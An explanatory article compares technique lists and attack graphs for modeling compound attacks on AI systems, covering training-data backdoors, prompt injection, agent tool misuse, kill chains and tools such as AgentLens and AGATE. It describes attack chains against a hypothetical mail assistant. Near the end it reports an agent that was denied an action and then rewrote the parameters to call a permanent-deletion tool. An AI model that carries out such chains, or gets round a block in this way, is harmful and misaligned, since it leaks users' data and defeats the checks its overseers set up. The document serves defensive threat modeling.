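# Attack graphs and technique lists for modeling compound attacks on AI systems

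## What technique lists and attack graphs are, and when AI systems are attacked

Technique lists and attack graphs are two ways to describe how someone could attack a computer system. A technique list names and describes methods of attack, without stating which ones make others possible. An attack graph is a diagram of one system. Its nodes are facts about the system and steps an attacker could take, and its edges show which of these depend on others. AI security adopted both from the defense of ordinary computer networks. Most teams that work on AI systems use lists. Some researchers think lists are a poor fit for attacks that begin while a model is in training and finish much later, inside a running product.

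### Three points of attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage when they happen. During training, an attacker may control some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. After deployment, most attacks work through the model's inputs. For products built on language models, it helps to divide deployment attacks further into attacks on the prompt and attacks on the agent.

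A training-time compromise is tampering with a model's training data, training process or weights (its learned parameters) before deployment. For example, someone could publish a free collection of emails with sample replies, in which a few emails contain an odd phrase and the replies to them do whatever the email asks. A model trained on the collection may behave normally until that phrase appears, and then do what the email asks. This is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. NIST observes that, among attacks on predictive models (those that classify or forecast), backdoors are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. A backdoor attack therefore takes two steps, because planting the backdoor has no effect until someone supplies the trigger. NIST also warns that organizations become more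 exposed as they rely on pre-trained models, including those they fine-tune (train further on a new dataset).

Prompt injection needs no access to training. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, often inside a document or web page, and the model follows them against the intent of its operator or user. For example, a shop might hide white text on its home page telling any AI assistant to recommend the shop. A user who asks for a summary of the page then gets an advertisement. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weakness to a lack of privilege separation. The model processes the developer's instructions, the user's request and text fetched from outside as a single sequence in one context, with only textual markers between them. Researchers usually report such an attack's strength as an attack success rate,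 the share of test attempts in which it achieves its stated goal.

An agent is a model running in a loop. The model receives a prompt and generates a call to a tool, other software executes the call, and the result goes back into the model's context. An agentic attack works through the agent's tools, memory, permissions or messages to other agents. For example, a programming assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer might read a project's instructions file, where a stranger has added a line asking for the owner's passwords to be uploaded, and run a command to upload them. The injected line is no more sophisticated than the shop's white text, but it does more damage because this model can run commands.

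The three categories overlap. Many agentic attacks start with a prompt injection, as this one does, and Wang and colleagues count poisoned training data as a "supply-chain" route for prompt injection. It is clearer to keep "prompt injection" for text in the model's input and to treat poisoned data as training-time compromise, because people disagree about how the two are related.

### Technique lists

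The best-known technique list for ordinary networks is MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) calls it the de facto standard among taxonomies of cyber threats. Each technique's entry includes advice on detection and mitigation. MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 lists serve a similar purpose for AI systems.

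NIST's taxonomy does slightly more than list attacks, because it links each class of attack to the capabilities an attacker must have. Backdoor poisoning, for instance, requires control of both training data and test data. But the taxonomy doesn't record which earlier attacks give the attacker that control, and a reader needs to know this as well to chain one attack to the next.

### From attack trees to logical attack graphs

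Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed drawing attacks as a tree with the attacker's goal at the root. Engineers in US aerospace and missile programs had been analyzing failures with similar diagrams, called fault trees, since the 1960s. Schneier's example is a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it improperly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Lower down, an eavesdropper has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. Both parts are necessary, which makes eavesdropping an AND node. (The bad installation is a close cousin of training-time compromise: the attacker does the work before the safe enters service.)

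The analyst then gives values to the leaves and passes them upward. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, an AND node only if all of them are. With costs in place of possibilities, the rules become

cost(OR) = the smallest cost among its children

cost(AND) = the sum of its children's costs

The only possible attacks in the sample tree are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. Schneier applied the same method to PGP, a program for encrypting email, and concluded that the length of the encryption key hardly matters, since recording the victim's keystrokes is so much easier than breaking the cipher. But a tree can only include attacks that someone has thought of. Schneier's instructions are to imagine every attack on the goal, do the same at each level of the tree, and pass the result to a colleague who may spot what is missing, a process that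 could take several months.

Phillips and Swiler proposed attack graphs in 1998, and by 2002 Templeton and Levitt had described attacks by what each one requires and what it provides for the next. But red teams (staff who play the attacker) still drew the graphs by hand, which Sheyner, Haines, Jha, Lippmann and Wing judged impractical beyond a hundred nodes. They automated the drawing in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

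In a state-based attack graph, each node is a complete snapshot of the network, covering the running services, the flaws, the connections between machines and the attacker's privileges on each machine. Each edge is one attack, whose preconditions hold in the snapshot before it and whose effects hold in the snapshot after it. Formally, the graph is a tuple G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is the set of states, τ ⊆ S × S is the set of possible transitions, S₀ is the set of starting states and Sₛ is the set of states in which the attacker has won. Any path from S₀ to Sₛ is a successful attack. A model checker, which is a program that searches a formal model for violations of a stated property, finds all of these paths.

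One path in their example network has four steps, each supplying something the next one needs. The intruder breaks into the first machine through its remote-login service, then plants a file on the second machine that makes it trust the first. The intruder then logs in to the second machine without a password and exploits a local flaw to take full control of it.

The number of snapshots grows quickly with the size of the network, and it can be hard to see in them which fact made a given step possible. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) introduced MulVAL, a tool that instead uses separate facts about a network and interaction rules, which are if-then rules giving the preconditions and result of an attack step. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) used MulVAL to produce what they called logical attack graphs. Each node in such a graph is a single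 statement, such as "the attacker can run programs on the web server", rather than a snapshot of the whole network. They describe logical attack graphs as showing why an attack can happen, and state-based graphs as showing how it can happen.

A logical attack graph has three kinds of node. The leaves are facts about the configuration. Attack steps are AND nodes, because all of a step's preconditions must hold. Results are OR nodes, because the attacker may have several ways to reach the same result. The table below shows an abridged part of an example from Ou, Boyer and McQueen, in which an intruder moves from a web server to a file server.

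| Node | Meaning | Kind | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The attacker controls the web server | Fact | |
| M | The file server runs a program with a known flaw | Fact | |
| N | The file server's settings let the web server write to it | Fact | |
| A | Break in through the flaw and change files | AND | W and M |
| B | Change files through the file-sharing service | AND | W and N |
| G | The attacker can change files on the file server | OR | A or B |

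W is given in the table, but in the full graph it is a result that the attacker reaches through a flaw in the web server's software. G = (W ∧ M) ∨ (W ∧ N), which simplifies to W ∧ (M ∨ N). A strict tree would have to show W twice, once under each step, whereas the graph has one W with two edges, so an analyst can easily see that both routes go through the web server.

Graphs of this type usually assume monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a capability once gained. For example, an intruder who has broken into a web server still has access to it after moving on to the file server. Ammann and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that this assumption holds for most attacks on computers. It also spares the analyst from tracking the order of events.

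### Enabling nodes and minimal cut sets

An enabling node is a condition that does little harm itself but makes a later attack step possible or more likely. The planted file in the four-step attack is an example. It makes one machine trust another without damaging or revealing anything. The password-free login, which regular users perform every day, depends on this file.

Both of the older fields have similar terms. The 2005 MulVAL paper calls all the preconditions of a rule its "enabling conditions", harmful or not. Fault trees have a special gate for a fault that takes effect only when an enabling condition is present. The NASA manual on fault trees, by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), stresses that severe accidents can result from several likely and nearly benign events, and that these combinations are often more detrimental to safety than a single rare disaster. Neither usage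 covers the phrase "or more likely". A plain logical graph can show that a step needs a condition, but it has no edge for a condition that only improves the attacker's odds. Bayesian attack graphs, which Liu and Man proposed in 2005, attach conditional probabilities to the edges for this purpose.

A minimal cut set is a set of conditions that together let the attacker reach the goal, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. The file-server graph has two minimal cut sets, {W, M} and {W, N}. The name comes from fault-tree analysis and can mislead, because "cutting" sounds like something a defender does. Fault-tree analysts use the term "minimal path sets" for the minimal sets of conditions whose removal stops the attacker. In the same graph, these are {W} and {M, N}. Sheyner and colleagues computed something close to a minimal path set, a "critical" set of attacks whose prevention guarantees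 that the intruder fails. When a report recommends "breaking the minimal cut sets", it means that the defender should remove at least one condition from each.

### A mail assistant with three agents

A company might give its staff an AI mail assistant made of three agents. The reader opens incoming email and summarizes it. The planner takes the summary, looks up whatever it needs in the mailbox and decides what to do. The sender writes and sends the resulting messages. All three run on the same model, so they share any fault in it. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters.

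The company fine-tuned the model on a dataset of business correspondence from a public website, without checking each example. It then trained the model to resist prompt injection by ignoring instructions inside other people's email. If the dataset planted a backdoor, this later training may have erased it, weakened it, or left it intact, and the company does not know which. Monotonicity is therefore much harder to assume here than for a web server.

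The attacker is an outsider with no account on the company's systems who wants confidential mail sent to an outside address. The attacker can plant examples in the public dataset before the company downloads it, and later email the company like anyone else. For the theft to work, the reader has to include the email's instruction in its summary, the planner has to act on that instruction, and the sender needs permission to write to addresses outside the company. The sender has that permission because its job is to answer customers.

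No single step looks alarming on its own. The poisoned examples don't leak any mail, and an email full of instructions may well fail against a model trained to ignore them. But if the examples taught the model to obey whenever a certain phrase appears, and that behavior survived the second round of training, the same email could succeed with the phrase added. The tampered dataset would then be an enabling node.

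In an afternoon, an analyst can go through a technique list and find entries for poisoned data, backdoors, prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools, with countermeasures for each. That covers a good deal of what the company needs. To build a graph, the analyst has to work out what each step requires and where the attacker would get it, and so has to decide whether an edge runs from the dataset to the email. Somebody has to write the rule for that edge, and the edge is a guess if nobody has measured whether such backdoors survive.

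The well-known slogan "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs" is the title of a 2015 Microsoft essay by John Lambert. The essay favors graphs because defenders' lists, which are inventories of a company's own machines, leave out the connections between those machines. A catalogue of techniques isn't an inventory of one system, so this criticism doesn't show whether a graph is better than a list for analyzing the mail assistant. That depends on what an analyst can learn about the assistant from each.

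## The case for technique lists

The company with the mail assistant can start using a technique list today because other people have already written it, which supporters of lists consider a major advantage. A list also gives everyone the same names for the same attacks. Most of its entries come from attacks that someone has carried out, at least in a laboratory, and its maintainers can add new entries without reworking the rest. Teams that build on a model someone else trained normally don't know everything about their own system, but they can still use a list.

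### How the main lists work

In 2021, MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, launched ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK that covers AI systems. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as Persistence, which means keeping access to a system over time. A technique is a method of achieving a tactic, such as Poison Training Data. Mitigations are defenses. Case studies are accounts of real attacks or researchers' exercises, with a technique listed for each step.

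MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of fall 2025. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, later counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The newer technique count probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable figure for 2025 is 112 (66 + 46).

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks ten risks to products built on large language models (LLMs) and gives attack scenarios and countermeasures for each. In the current edition, dated August 3, 2026, prompt injection is first, supply chain is fourth, and data and model poisoning is fifth.

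In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, separate from its LLM list. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. The mail assistant needs both lists.

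The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy is closer to a reference work on the research literature than to a checklist, and NIST doesn't present its definitions as exhaustive.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) tried to cover in one scheme what they thought other schemes covered only in part. The first release has 19 objectives (an attacker's goals), 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A fourth level, procedures, is for the exact tools and code used in an attack. The team didn't try to count procedures because they change too quickly. Their comparison of existing lists gives ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, which seems harsh because MITRE had added techniques for attacks on agents a few months earlier. ATLAS now has entries such as *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in which an attacker alters a tool that an agent already uses.

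### What a team gains from a list

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends that teams assess ATLAS because, in its experience, people without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. At the mail company, the data team might describe a risk as unchecked training examples while the security team describes it as a supplier problem. Both teams can look up the same page under AML.T0020, the ATLAS code for Poison Training Data.

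The lists also refer to one another. Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, which predates the 2025 framework, matches each of its threats to an OWASP entry and an ATLAS technique where one exists. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security-testing company Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps all ten risks to specific versions of nine other frameworks. Chang and colleagues want to go further and add AI attacks to STIX, a machine-readable format that security teams already use to share threat reports.

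The labels in this vocabulary are sometimes inconsistent, but editors can fix that. OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so poisoning was LLM03 in the 2023 edition, LLM04 in the 2025 edition and LLM05 in the 2026 edition. Respan advises teams to record the edition along with the number. In the Cisco report, OB-002 means data theft in one worked example and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) in the appendix.

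The second argument is that lists rest on evidence. Since 2025, MITRE has given each ATLAS technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. The copy of ATLAS on PromptRiskDB, a third-party site, rates Poison Training Data as realized.

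For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against real incidents. According to Invicti, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The community's vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it so heavily that few clean examples reach a public database. That may be right, but the count can't confirm it, because a well-defended attack and an unimportant one would both produce few incidents.

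Chang and colleagues object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks at the expense of forward-looking scenarios. A supporter could reply that this is a reason to trust it. Schneier's attack trees depended on what the analyst could imagine, and it is easy to draw a link between two steps that is plausible but untested. However, CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a training company, oversells the evidence when it describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems", since several of those about tampered models were exercises by researchers.

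A technique list takes little work to maintain because its entries are mostly independent. MITRE (2021) listed 30 techniques in an early version of ATLAS, and the list had more than doubled by fall 2025. Cunningham (2026), writing for a MITRE research center, describes a further expansion with new techniques, mitigations and case studies. Each addition helps every organization that uses the list, whereas a graph of the mail assistant helps one company, which has to revise it whenever the assistant changes.

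Lists also make it easy to check for gaps. ATT&CK Navigator displays techniques as a grid. According to TFiR, a technology news site, security teams lay a criminal group's known techniques over their own defenses to see what is missing. MITRE (2022) added similar overlays for ATLAS case studies, so the mail company could go through the techniques of a past attack one at a time. Respan warns that these checks can give false comfort. Anyone who can converse with an agent can test it for some of the OWASP risks, but tests for supply-chain compromise and poisoning require access to the systems that built the model. A company that has only sent hostile emails to its assistant should report poisoning as untested.

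Technique lists can also help with systems that nobody fully understands. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine divides threat modeling into four questions, starting with "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" It assigns ATLAS and the OWASP lists to the second question and argues that a taxonomy alone is insufficient. But a company can make progress on the second question even if it can't answer the first well. The mail company has never seen the data its open-weight model was trained on, but it can still read the entry on poisoning and start checking where its fine-tuning examples came from.

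OWASP's advice in the 2026 edition strengthens this argument. Invicti quotes it as "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and OWASP instead recommends building the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage. Excessive Agency, the third entry on the list, covers damaging actions by a model regardless of what made it misbehave. For the mail assistant, the company could require a person to approve any message to a new outside address. That would stop the theft whether the model obeyed the attacker because of a backdoor or an ordinary prompt injection, without anyone having to determine whether the attack graph has an edge from the dataset to the email.

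This is probably the best argument for lists, but it depends on the control stopping every attempt. The attacker can pose as a customer, and an employee who approves a hundred messages a day may let a bad one through. If the control stops only some attempts, then how often the model follows the attacker's instructions matters again, and therefore so does whether the dataset made it more likely to follow them.

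### Where the lists put poisoning and prompt injection

| List | Training-data poisoning | Prompt injection | Stated link |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), under Resource Development and Persistence | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | A backdoor trigger activates the poisoning later; the definition of poisoning doesn't mention prompt injection |
| OWASP LLM list | LLM05 in 2026, LLM04 in 2025 | LLM01 | In the 2025 text, prompt injection can be a way to insert misleading data |
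| OWASP agentic list | No entry of its own | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | A general mapping to the LLM list |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Training stage | Deployment stage | Backdoor poisoning requires control of both training data and later inputs |
| Cisco framework | AITech-6.1, under Feedback Loop Manipulation | AITech-1.1 and 1.2, under Goal Hijacking | A general remark that techniques can be steps in longer chains |

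Every list covers prompt injection, and all but the agentic one have a place for poisoned training data, but they do little to connect the two. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* comes close to the mail assistant's problem. It covers backdoors and names data theft and hidden command execution as possible results. But where it mentions prompt injection, it treats the injection as a way to get bad data or biased output into the system. The mail assistant raises the opposite question of whether poisoning helps a later injection.

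The 2026 edition moves a little closer. According to Respan, the poisoning entry now covers attacks on the fine-tuning process that remove a model's safety behavior or install triggers. Resistance to prompt injection is arguably a safety behavior, and removing it would make later injections easier. A reader who knows something about how companies train models to resist injection could infer this from the entry.

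Chang and colleagues place each technique under a single objective for simplicity, but they note that many techniques serve several objectives or act as intermediate steps. They call one of them, Detection Evasion, an "enabling technique" for nearly all the other objectives, and its subtechniques include Backdoors and Trojans. The framework therefore links backdoors to later attacks, but on the grounds that evasion keeps those attacks hidden. A backdoor that makes a model more likely to obey an email would help in a different way. Training Data Poisoning has a separate entry, and none of its three subtechniques involves planting a backdoor.

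An edge in an attack graph means that one thing helps bring about another, and the mappings between lists don't show this either. When Cisco matches Training Data Poisoning to AML.T0020, it means that the two names cover roughly the same attack. A team could follow every mapping in the OWASP appendix and find nine descriptions of poisoning without learning what poisoning makes possible.

### How flat the lists are

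A completely flat list has no order or connections among its entries. All of these lists have some structure, and ATLAS has a fair amount.

The ATLAS matrix lists tactics in a rough order, from Reconnaissance to Impact. Many attacks proceed this way, but MITRE doesn't require them to. Kill chains are stricter because they divide attacks into fixed stages. Poison Training Data appears under both Resource Development and Persistence because attackers can use it to prepare an attack or to keep influence over a system. MITRE gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples of what attackers leave behind to keep that influence.

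The definitions also refer to one another. In MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, the poisoned data can arrive through AI Supply Chain Compromise, or the attacker can plant it after gaining Initial Access. Data samples carrying a backdoor trigger activate the flaw later. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* refers back to the poisoning technique and forward to the supply-chain one. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* includes training on poisoned data among the ways to produce a poisoned model. A reader can assemble a path from these definitions:

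Poison Training Data → Publish Poisoned Datasets → AI Supply Chain Compromise → Poison AI Model → Insert Backdoor Trigger

That path covers most of the first half of the attack on the mail assistant, and it comes from a supposedly flat list. But the reader has to assemble it, and the arrows don't all mean the same thing. Publishing a dataset is one of several ways to deliver it, whereas a backdoor does nothing without its trigger. The path also stops at the trigger. None of these definitions connects the trigger to LLM Prompt Injection, even though the trigger phrase and the injected instruction would arrive in the same email to the mail assistant.

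One entry in OWASP's 2026 list, Hidden Context Exposure, fits the definition of an enabling node quite well. It covers leaks of a model's concealed instructions, tool descriptions and similar material. Invicti explains that OWASP treats such a leak mainly as an amplifier. The leak may be harmless on its own, but it lets an attacker aim prompt injections more precisely, and in the worst cases it can lead to running code on the victim's machines. The editors of a list can therefore state that one weakness makes another worse.

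The ATLAS case studies have the most structure, because their steps are numbered in order. In one of them, PoisonGPT, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open-source language model in 2023 so that it would state a false fact. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where other people could have downloaded it and spread the falsehood. PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *PoisonGPT*, has seven steps and names seven techniques.

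The order is easy to follow. The researchers obtained the original model, changed its weights, compared the changed model's accuracy with the original's, and uploaded the result under a similar name. But the record numbers every step the same way, so it doesn't show which ones the attack needed. The attack required the change to the weights. The accuracy test only showed that users were unlikely to notice the change, and the upload would have worked without the test. In a logical attack graph, the changed weights would be a precondition of the harmful result, and the test would probably not appear.

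A numbered sequence also can't show alternative routes. PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack* covers another ATLAS case, in which Trend Micro researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed on the internet. About 70 percent let outsiders make changes, and the registries held over 1,000 different AI models. An attacker could have replaced one of those models in place, without publishing anything or waiting for a download. Both cases end with a victim running a tampered model, so a graph would join them at an OR node. In ATLAS they are separate records, of seven and nine steps. A reader can find both through the techniques they share, but has to notice that either route would work.

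Sometimes the missing dependency is in the prose. In a third case, on PromptRiskDB, a researcher registers an organization on Hugging Face under a target company's name. Employees join because the name looks right. They upload private models, which the researcher can read and change as the account's owner. The text explains how each step made the next possible, so an analyst could turn it into interaction rules fairly easily. Doing this with software would be harder, because the dependencies are in ordinary sentences and the only explicit structure is the numbering.

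The PoisonGPT case has no step that tests whether a planted change survives further training. It goes from the download to the harm, as if users would run the model unchanged. That gap matters to the mail company, which trained its model twice more before using it.

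## The case for ordered stages and for graphs of the running system

Some researchers want more structure than a list provides, without having to write a rule for every attack step. One approach divides attacks into ordered stages, so that a defender can look for a place to interrupt them. Another uses software to analyze a real agent's code before release or track its data while it runs. Both can help the mail company trace a route from a hostile email to a leaked message. They work less well for anything that happened to the model before the company installed it.

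### Attacks in stages

The best-known staged model for ordinary networks is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defense company Lockheed Martin. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* adapts it to applications built on AI models and has five stages. In the recon stage, the attacker finds out how outside data reaches the model and which tools the application uses. In the poison stage, the attacker places malicious input where the model will process it. The hijack stage begins when the model takes in that input and its output starts to serve the attacker. In the persist stage, the input stays in a memory or shared database and works again later. The impact stage is the harm itself, such as a payment or a leak. For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop in which the attacker replaces a hijacked agent's goals or uses the agent to poison more data sources.

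NVIDIA's worked example is a question-answering tool that retrieves documents from a database, including comments from a public forum. An attacker posts a comment containing an instruction written in invisible characters. When another user asks about the same topic, the tool retrieves the comment along with internal documents, and the model puts the internal text into a web address. The user's browser loads the address, which sends the text to the attacker's server. The company could filter out the invisible characters, process forum text and internal documents in separate model calls, or strip web addresses from the output. Any of these might stop the theft, and the company can choose among them without knowing who the attacker is or how the comment is worded.

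*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven stages for attacks that use "promptware", its word for inputs that exploit an application's model to carry out malicious activity, as malware does on a computer. Schneier, one of the four researchers, had proposed attack trees in 1999.

| Stage | What happens | When the attacker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection | Always |
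| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would refuse | If the model would refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model look for files, tools and other targets | If the attacker doesn't already know them |
| Persistence | The instructions stay in memory or in documents the model will retrieve | For command and control, or to avoid injecting them again |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Optional |
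| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Optional |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or runs code | Always |

Brodt and colleagues' model is more than a sequence of stages, because command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches untrusted data from the internet. A logical attack graph would represent this as an AND node with two preconditions. They also accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time.

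The paper applies the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 attacks cross four or more stages according to the abstract, but at least 15 according to the introduction. The results table supports the higher figure. It lists 22 such attacks, 13 that cross four stages and 9 that cross five, the most any attack reached. Fifteen is the number from 2025 and 2026 alone.

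One of the five-stage attacks, a 2024 demonstration called Morris II, targeted email assistants much like the mail company's. It arrived by email, used role-play to get around the model's restrictions and remained in the database of past messages. It then stole data and copied itself into outgoing mail.

The count is a little less impressive than it sounds. All 36 attacks have an entry for the first and last stages, and 33 have one for privilege escalation. Each four-stage attack consists of those three plus either persistence or lateral movement. Some entries are also generous. The privilege-escalation entry for an attack called GeminiJack is "Zero-click RAG", which describes how a document reached the model rather than a jailbreak. Many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the rise from no such attacks in 2023 to 15 of 21 in the latest period may partly reflect what researchers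 chose to try. The survey does show that attacks often continue past the injected instruction, where defenders have fewer tools. Brodt and colleagues found three types of defense against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

### Paths and flows

A single order doesn't suit every attack. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes five paths instead:

- A user's prompt makes the model misuse a tool.
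- Instructions in a fetched web page, file or email do the same.
- The attacker uses one tool to prepare an attack through another, for example by having a code tool write a file that a file reader later opens.
- Someone plants documents in the collection that the agent searches, and a later query retrieves them.
- A compromised agent passes hostile instructions to other agents.

The theft from the mail assistant combines the second path with the last, because the instruction arrives by email and then moves from the reader to the planner.

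Dehghantanha also separates attackers' goals into enablers, which increase the attacker's leverage, and outcomes, which do the damage. Supply-chain compromise and planting a backdoor are both enablers. This distinction is close to the idea of an enabling node, but it classifies kinds of goal and doesn't identify which later step a particular backdoor would help.

Attack Flow, a format from a MITRE research center, records one attack in detail. In *Attack Flow*, Cunningham and Robbins (2026) introduce its fourth version with an intrusion in which investigators have found the foothold, the move to another system and the theft. They point out that a list of those techniques wouldn't show what enabled each step. A flow connects the attacker's actions to conditions and assets. In an example from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, an asset identifies the scrambled password that the attacker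 took from a machine's memory, and a later action cracks that password. An ATLAS case study has numbered steps, but links of this kind appear only in its prose.

Since July 2026, Attack Flow has supported ATLAS, so an analyst can put poisoned data and an ordinary network intrusion in one diagram. The new version also uses AI to draft flows from written reports and suggests techniques that tend to occur together. An analyst still has to check the suggestions, because two techniques can appear in the same reports without either enabling the other.

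### Building a graph from an agent's code

Developers can't use a kill chain to find out whether their particular agent has a route from a web page to a command line. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such routes in the agent's code. The tool first builds a graph whose nodes are components of the agent, such as tools, memory and the functions that call the model. An edge means that one component calls, controls or passes data to another. The tool then labels components with possible weaknesses, which it finds by using public vulnerability databases and having an AI coding agent search the code. It also records guardrails such as permission checks.

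Next, the tool searches for paths from places where outside content enters, such as a prompt or an uploaded file, to dangerous operations, such as running a command. After removing near-duplicates, it ranks the paths:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

A path's severity is the sum of the scores for its weaknesses. Both severity and length are divided by the largest value among the remaining paths, so the most severe path would score 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 if it were half as long as the longest. Lv and colleagues tested every remaining path, so their results don't show whether the ranking is useful.

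For each path, a language model writes a malicious input and a conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent toward the dangerous operation. AgentLens runs the conversation against the real agent, with its guardrails on, and checks whether the agent did something unsafe. Security experts then review the findings.

Lv and colleagues audited five popular open-source coding agents. They tested 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. Each audit took about 40 minutes. The number of weaknesses in an agent did not reliably predict the number of paths. Goose had 303 labeled components but only 12 distinct paths, whereas Aider had 60 components and 19 paths.

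AgentLens also found more vulnerabilities than two existing tools. In Langflow, a program for building AI applications, it found 11. AgentFuzz, which looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, found 3, and Agent Audit, which analyzes code without running it, found none. In Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3. In a separate test, AgentLens found 15 of 20 publicly known flaws in an agent called OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, found at most 2 in each of three attempts on its own.

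One experiment comes close to comparing a list with a graph, although its list was an inventory of one system's weaknesses rather than a catalogue like ATLAS. Lv and colleagues removed the paths from AgentLens but kept the weakness labels, so the language model had to infer the connections from the source code. This version confirmed fewer vulnerabilities in Aider than the full tool did, and Lv and colleagues report similar trends for the other agents.

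An outsider can't always exploit a confirmed vulnerability alone. In the case that Lv and colleagues describe in most detail, a project's instructions file contains an internal web address that can expose cloud credentials, and Aider requests the address without checking where it leads. But AgentLens, playing the user, asked Aider to fetch the address, and Aider requires the user's confirmation before fetching. An attacker who controlled only the file would need a real user to ask for the fetch and confirm it. Lv and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell how many flaws in the five agents remain undiscovered.

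### Following data while the agent runs

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers harm from a series of ordinary actions. In its opening example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but the value is the server's API credential, and once it is in the record, whoever controls the domain can read it.

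AGATE sits between the model and its tools. For each action the model proposes, AGATE checks who authorized the action and where the data in it came from. Authorization can come from the operator's settings or from a real approval in the surrounding software, but not from a document's claim that someone has approved a refund, for example. An approval covers one exact request and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

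To track data, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the text the agent reads and looks for matches in what the agent tries to send. On the mail assistant, it could detect that a message to an outside address contains text from a confidential email. Ordinary code makes these decisions without using a language model.

The main study ran 63 scenarios in two rounds on each of two platforms, for 252 runs. Twelve scenarios involved business tools for tasks such as refunds and mailbox maintenance. On the platform where AGATE could block actions, the agent made the call the researchers were watching for in 2 of the 12. On the other platform, where AGATE could only flag actions, the agent made the call in all 12. The platforms also differed in other ways. In particular, an instruction that carried the scenario's content reached the agent only on the platform without blocking. Zhang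 and colleagues don't treat the difference in results as a measure of AGATE's benefit.

The more informative of the two calls on the blocking platform came after AGATE denied an action during a mailbox cleanup. The agent rewrote the parameters and called a simulated tool for permanent deletion. The other call was a legitimate message to the right recipient.

AGATE also denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight denials were for legitimate reuse of text, which a system that matches copied content can't distinguish from theft. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

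AGATE records each run as a graph of inputs, actions and effects. The researchers rebuilt the graphs from stored events, and the rebuilt graphs matched the live versions for all 63 scenarios on both platforms. The records are therefore consistent, but they may be incomplete. In an earlier deployment, one effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the record had no event for it.

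### Where a tampered model would appear

Suppose the mail company's dataset did plant a backdoor. The methods would represent it quite differently.

| Method | How it treats the model | Place for tampering before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Chain | As the target | The poison stage, alongside prompt injection |
| Promptware Kill Chain | As the target | None, since promptware acts only while the model is in use |
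| Dehghantanha's paths | As part of the trusted base | Among the attackers and goals, but not at the start of any path |
| Attack Flow | No fixed assumption | An action, if the analyst adds one |
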